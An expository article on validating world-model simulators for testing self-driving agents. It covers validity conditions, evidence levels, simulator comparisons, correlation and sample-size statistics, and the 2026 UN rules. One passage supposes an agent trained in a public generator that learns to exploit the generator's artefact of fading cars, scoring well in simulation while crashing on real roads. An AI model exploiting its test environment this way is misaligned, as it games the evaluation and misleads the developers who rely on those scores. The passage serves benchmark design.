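Suppose an agent hits a parked car in fog that a world model generated. The developer wants to know whether it would do the same in real fog. The failure is evidence about real driving if three conditions hold:

1. The scene could occur on a real road.
2. A competent driver could handle it.
3. The failure comes from the change the tester intended and not from an artefact of the simulator.

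### A case that breaks each condition

A program that searches for collisions might find that an agent hits a pedestrian who runs into the road at 15 metres per second. No sprinter is that fast, so the collision fails the first condition, that the scene be possible. The tester can rule out such scenes by limiting how fast other road users move and accelerate. A rare scene, such as a horse on a city street, still meets the condition. Its rarity matters only when the tester estimates a failure rate.

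The second condition fails if a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. Even if the driver reacts instantly, the car needs about 12 metres to stop on a dry road. But a driver who had slowed to 20 km/h beside the parked vans could stop within about 7.5 metres, even after taking a second to react. The same event can therefore be a fair test if the agent has chosen its own speed on the approach. XPeng's simulations in *X-World 1.6* start with a stretch of recording from before the event, which gives the agent time to respond. Fail2Drive's expert drives similarly check for impossible scenes by showing that a program with full information can get through.

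The collision in the fog breaks the third condition if the world model drew the parked car as empty road. The simulator still has a box for the car in its layout, so it counts a collision with something the agent could not see. Artefacts can also come from sources other than poor images. In LaWanle, the same agents passed very different shares of turns in three simulators, which also differed in their cameras and controllers.

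To test the third condition, the tester can generate the same drive without fog. If the agent still hits the car, the fog did not cause the collision. The clear drive has to be generated too, because comparing generated fog with a real recording changes both the weather and the source of the images.

### Whether a world model follows the car's actions

In a closed-loop test, images must look realistic and respond correctly to the agent's steering. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels of evidence for world models used in testing. Each level also requires the ones below it.

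| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stable |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos |
| L2 | The reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator refuses inputs outside them |
| L3 | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from the agent's |
| L4 | Within the stated conditions, simulated results correlate with real ones |

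They measured part of the first three levels for Vista and Epona, two driving world models that other groups released in 2024 and 2025. For each of 400 nuScenes clips, they gave the model a path for one of eight manoeuvres. A separate network then estimated from the generated video which manoeuvre the car had made and where it had gone.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet video distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
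| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked slightly more realistic, but Epona followed commands much better. Both models matched the commanded manoeuvre more often than the 12.5% expected from random guessing, so they do respond to actions, but not reliably enough for a test of steering. An agent might swerve around an obstacle and then receive images in which the car is still heading for it. The measuring network was off by an average of 0.77 metres on real clips, which accounts for only part of the error.

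These figures don't apply to every world model. OmniDreams receives an updated layout of lanes and road users at each step, which should keep the video closer to the car's true position, but Oefinger and colleagues did not test it.

Image realism is a better guide to the narrower question of whether an agent's perception works the same on rendered images as on real ones. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) tests object detectors and a mapping network on real images and on images rendered from reconstructed scenes. Two standard measures of image similarity were strong indicators of how much the results differed. These measures don't cover how the scene reacts to the agent. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) makes a related point about models that generate traffic, finding that a model with a high realism score may still be a poor environment for training an agent.

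### Swapping the renderer

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* contains the most controlled comparison of two simulators for camera-based driving. Basant and colleagues kept the traffic program, vehicle physics and starting positions the same and changed only the source of the images. Four agents ranked in the same order with NuRec's reconstructed images as with generated ones.

Concluding that OmniDreams predicts real driving also requires showing that NuRec does. Basant and colleagues argue that NuRec does so near the recorded path, because it fitted each scene to the recording. This is a good argument for the images, but a test drive also depends on how other road users behave and how the car responds to steering. Both sets of runs used the same programs to simulate these, so errors in those programs would affect both simulators without reducing their agreement.

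The agents also planned every 533 milliseconds in both simulators, instead of every 100 milliseconds as in the usual protocol, to match the groups of images that OmniDreams produces. The comparison therefore can't show whether slower planning changes the results.

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents on real nuScenes images and on Gaussian-splatting versions of the same scenes, and the agents' L2 errors were very close. Similar errors don't prove that an agent perceives the two kinds of image alike, because VAD had kept a fairly low L2 error on nuScenes even with all its cameras blanked. Lin and colleagues trust the rendering only near the recorded path, and when they generate training data they discard drives that stray too far from it.

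### Xiaomi's comparison with road tests

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that also makes cars, tested six versions of its driving agent both in a world model and on the road (*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, 2026). Xiaomi reports that the simulated and road rankings of these versions match for two kinds of error, with a Pearson correlation of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for braking too late.

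Xiaomi doesn't explain the minus signs, but most likely the two scales run in opposite directions. For example, the simulation might count errors while the road test measures the distance driven between errors, so a better version would have a lower number in simulation and a higher one on the road. If both numbers counted errors, a correlation of −0.88 would mean that versions with more errors in simulation tended to have fewer on the road, which would contradict Xiaomi's statement that the rankings match.

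Six versions are too few to establish how strong the relationship is. The usual method for a confidence interval transforms the size of the correlation, r, into

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n versions. With r = 0.88 and n = 6, z is 1.376 and the 95% margin is 1.96/√3, or 1.132. Converting the two ends back gives a correlation between about 0.24 and 0.99. For 0.84, the interval is about 0.09 to 0.98. With 30 versions, a correlation of 0.88 would have an interval of 0.76 to 0.94.

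If the order matches exactly, it is stronger evidence than the correlations. Six versions can be ranked in 720 ways, so chance would rarely produce a perfect match. But versions of one agent tend to improve over time, and almost any reasonable test would rank them roughly by date. Xiaomi also gives correlations for only two errors, as examples, and doesn't report the underlying scores or the distance driven on the road. The comparison is a promising sign that simulated tests can track real ones, but it doesn't show that a particular failure in the simulator would happen on the road.

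### How an inaccurate simulator can still rank agents correctly

A developer who only wants to choose between two agents doesn't need accurate simulated scores. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) points out that a ranking depends on the difference between the simulator's errors for the two agents. If A and B are the agents' true scores and e is the simulator's error for each, the simulated difference is

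(A − B) + (e_A − e_B)

A simulator that scores both agents 20 points too low still ranks them correctly, but one that scores only the better agent too low can reverse the order.

*PrimeSim* (2026) tests eight robot-arm agents in a conventional simulator and in two world models. One world model, a public video model further trained on the tasks, had a correlation of 0.91 with the conventional simulator, slightly higher than Xiaomi's, but it still got the three best agents wrong.

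| Agent | Success in the conventional simulator (%) | Success in the world model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 85.0 | 66.7 |
| Second | 82.0 | 69.3 |
| Third | 79.0 | 67.0 |

The world model scored the best agent 18.3 points too low and the second-best 12.7 points too low. These errors differ by 5.6 points, more than the 3 points that actually separate the two agents, so the model reversed their order. A developer who relied on it would have picked the wrong agent despite the high correlation. PrimeSim's own world model ranked all eight agents correctly and was never off by more than 7 points.

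Such errors can be large. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), which used a simulator built from reconstructed scenes, the agent that did better in simulation also did better on a real robot in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, one agent succeeded 40% of the time on the real robot and 37.5% in simulation, while the other succeeded 35% of the time on the real robot and 73.75% in simulation.

Agreement between simulated and real rankings can also depend on which agents are compared. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions may misrank an agent that reaches new states or exploits a simulator artefact. Xiaomi's six versions were all its own, so they don't show how its simulator would rank a very different agent. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* therefore proposes using simulated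 drives to decide which agents to compare first, but relying only on real results to rule an agent out.

### Other checks against real drives

A few smaller studies compare simulated driving with real driving more directly. *DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) rebuilds a real scene, compares agents' success rates in the reconstruction and in the scene itself, and concludes that the reconstruction is a useful indicator of real performance. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns a recording into a CARLA scene and uses Gaussian splatting for the camera images. In one urban scenario, a camera-based agent's driving was closer to its real reference runs with these images than with CARLA's ordinary ones.

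*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) covers more drives but simpler ones. It re-ran 50 clips of following another car or reacting to a cut-in, and measured how far the simulated car drifted from the real drive. It ran the clips once with rendered images and once without images, using the perception results from the real drive. The drift was similar, so the rendered images added little error. When following another car or reacting to a cut-in, the car mostly stays in its lane, where reconstruction works best.

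Each simulator's developers made these comparisons themselves, as NVIDIA and Xiaomi did. Oefinger et al. and Lin et al. tested simulators from other groups, but neither team compared an agent's simulated drives with its drives on a road. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from recordings of real junctions, explains why such comparisons are difficult. The same cars and pedestrians never return to a junction in the same arrangement, and recreating the scene on a public road would endanger others. Researchers would also have to adapt each agent to a real car's sensors, computer and controls.

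### How far world models are from being simulators

*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 200 works on world models for driving, robotics and games, and compares the models with conventional simulators on eight capabilities, including physics, control and stability. It finds that world models can already replace a simulator for interaction and control in certain settings. The models still can't guarantee that a scene obeys physical laws, and long simulations are hard to reproduce exactly.

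A conventional simulator calculates motion from equations and gives the same result for the same input. A world model generates a likely continuation based on its training, so an object may vanish or a collision may look wrong. The same action can also have different visible results from one run to the next.

The survey also found that only 6 of 163 papers describing a system offered a way to look up object states or physical quantities while the simulation runs. Without this, a tester has to judge from the video whether the car hit something. AlpaSim instead computes collisions from the road users' positions.

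### Whether a generator can supply anything new

A world model learns from recorded drives, so one can object that it only rearranges what the recording cars have already encountered. It may also be least reliable in the scenes testers most need. A badly behaved agent may steer towards a kerb at speed, for example, but people recording drives rarely do, so the model has few examples from which to predict what happens next. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. The same problem applies to weather. Rain, fog and snow together make up only about 6% of ZYT-World's training data.

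A generated scene can be new to the agent even if it is not new to the generator. If the generator has learned from thousands of hours of driving in snow and the agent has trained only on dry roads, generated snow is out of distribution for the agent. The objection that generated scenes are not new is much stronger when one company trains both models on the same recordings. The generator may still produce new combinations, such as a familiar junction with unfamiliar traffic, but neither model has learned about anything the recordings lack.

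Developers can also reply that their models learn from much more than driving. NVIDIA built OmniDreams by training Cosmos, a general video model, on driving. Xiaomi added internet videos, robot recordings and crashes staged in simulators including CARLA to its training data. It also used another video model to turn 10,000 ordinary driving clips into scenes with unusual hazards, which people then checked. A model that has learned from videos of horses and falling rocks could plausibly put them on a road even if no recording car ever encountered them.

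So far, developers have mostly supported this reply with examples. Xiaomi shows a horse appearing in city traffic, a snowy road at night and rocks rolling onto a mountain road. Basant and colleagues show unusual objects moving through generated streets. These examples show that the models can generate such scenes, but not how often the motion is right or whether agents react as they would to real events.

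Some studies have tested driving world models on new places and paths. The model in *ReSim* (2025) never trained on the nuScenes dataset, but its predicted videos of nuScenes streets looked more realistic than those of earlier models trained on it. OmniDreams kept its image quality better than NuRec when agents left the recorded path. Both results concern appearance. For actions that a good driver wouldn't take, *ReSim* compared models by which videos people preferred, but viewers can't reliably judge whether a car on a wet bend would have slid another metre.

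A stronger test would withhold real snow recordings from both the generator and the agent. The tester would generate snowy versions of clear drives and compare the agent's errors on them with its errors on the withheld recordings. If a detector in the agent misses 30% of pedestrians in generated snow and 31% in real snow, that supports using generated snow to test perception, but it doesn't show that braking distances in generated snow are right.

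Even a model that reproduced its training data perfectly would need a way to detect requests that fall outside that data. Oefinger and colleagues include this ability in level L2, but note that nobody has yet developed a general method for doing it reliably.

### Why a generated failure rate is not a road failure rate

A tester can generate rare scenes as often as they like, so the overall failure rate depends on how many they include. Suppose a tester generates 500 drives on dry roads and 500 in snow, and the agent fails on 5 of the dry drives and 100 of the snowy ones. The overall failure rate is 10.5%. If the agent failed at the same rate in each condition in a city where only 2% of drives are in snow, its overall failure rate there would be about 1.4%.

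Importance weighting corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated road failure rate over n scenes is

(1/n) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × failure(x)

where failure(x) is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it succeeds.

| Condition | Share on the road | Share in the test | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
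| Dry | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 5 | 9.8 |
| Snow | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 100 | 4.0 |

The weighted failures add up to 13.8 in 1,000 drives, so the estimated road failure rate is 1.38%. The 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the dry drives, because they make up nearly all real driving and their estimate is based on only five failures. A test designed to find failures in snow is therefore inefficient for estimating the overall rate.

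A tester who doesn't know how often it snows can still use the failure rates to estimate a range. If it snows on 0.5% to 5% of drives, the overall failure rate would be between about 1.1% and 2.0%. For many scenes, even a range is hard to justify. Nobody has counted how often a cyclist swerves around a van at a particular distance and speed, and a search for collisions usually doesn't provide a known q(x). The tester should then report a separate failure rate for each condition, or just describe the failures, without combining them into a road rate.

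Weighting also can't correct for scenes that the generator never produces. If flooded roads occur in reality but not in the test, q(x) is zero for them and no weight can account for them. Weighting doesn't remove errors in the simulation either. If generated snow hides pedestrians more than real snow does, the weighted failure rate will still be too high.

### How many paired scenes a test needs

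Paired scenes are better suited to measuring how much one change harms an agent. Let b be the share of pairs in which the agent passes the familiar version and fails the changed one, and c the share in which the reverse happens. The drop in its success rate is b − c. The number of pairs needed is approximately

n = 7.85 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

With the factor of 7.85, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. The table's figures apply when the agent's results differ in a fifth of the pairs.

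| Drop in success rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 15 points | About 70 |
| 10 points | About 160 |
| 5 points | About 630 |
| 2 points | About 3,900 |

Fail2Drive's 100 pairs are enough to detect a 15-point drop, the average for its seven agents, if results differ in about a fifth of the pairs. They are too few to study its 17 scenario classes separately. Each class has about six pairs, so in a single run only a drop from six passes to none would be statistically significant.

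A generator makes it practical to test 4,000 pairs, but they count as 4,000 only if they are independent. If a tester makes 200 variations of each of 20 streets, an agent that misreads one street may fail most of its 200 variations. The result then depends mainly on the 20 streets, and adding variations does little to reduce the uncertainty. The tester should add streets instead, and calculate the margin of error by street.

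### Why a published generator needs refreshing

Once a generator is public, developers can train agents in it. New seeds prevent an agent from memorising individual scenes, but not from learning how that generator behaves. Suppose a world model tends to make other cars fade away when the ego vehicle gets very close. An agent trained in that model might learn to push into small gaps, and it would score well on new scenes from the same model but hit other cars on the road.

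Xiaomi and XPeng both train and test agents in their world models. XPeng's road testers noticed improvements in these agents, but the company has not published measurements. Xiaomi tested such an agent on NAVSIM, which uses recorded images that don't share the world model's faults. A result from a separate test bed is more informative than a higher score in the simulator where the agent trained.

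Organisers therefore need to change the generator from time to time, or add a second one built differently, as well as draw new test scenes. They also need to run some older agents in the new version so that scores stay comparable. Any comparison with real drives would have to be repeated too, because evidence that results in one version track results on the road doesn't automatically apply to the next.

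### How the UN rules treat virtual tests

The global rules on automated driving that a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026 let manufacturers use virtual tests but require them to validate the simulators. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the framework. Manufacturers must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The main regulation, number 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

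UN News reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. Under the draft regulation summarised in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers must also show that their track and road tests are credible. GlobalAutoRegs notes that a related proposal for a global technical regulation calls for virtual, track and road tests, so a manufacturer that follows it will have real results to compare with its simulated ones.

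Another proposal, dated 10 June 2026, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools (GlobalAutoRegs lists the text). Oefinger and colleagues similarly require stated conditions at level L2. A world model's limits are harder to state than a conventional simulator's because they depend on what its training videos contained.

The rules also require the agent to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. A collision that no competent driver could have avoided would presumably not count against the system, which matches the second condition for a valid generated failure.

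It is less clear how a manufacturer could prove that a world model is credible. Oefinger and colleagues found that established methods for approving simulators assume a physics-based program that engineers can check against measurements, and that nobody had adapted them to generated video. A manufacturer could begin on a test track, where it can repeat an event that would never recur on a public road. It could send a dummy pedestrian into the car's path 50 times, generate the same event in the world model, and compare when the agent brakes and where the car stops. If the results matched, they would support using generated tests for similar events at similar speeds, but the manufacturer would need separate evidence for snow or a crowded junction.
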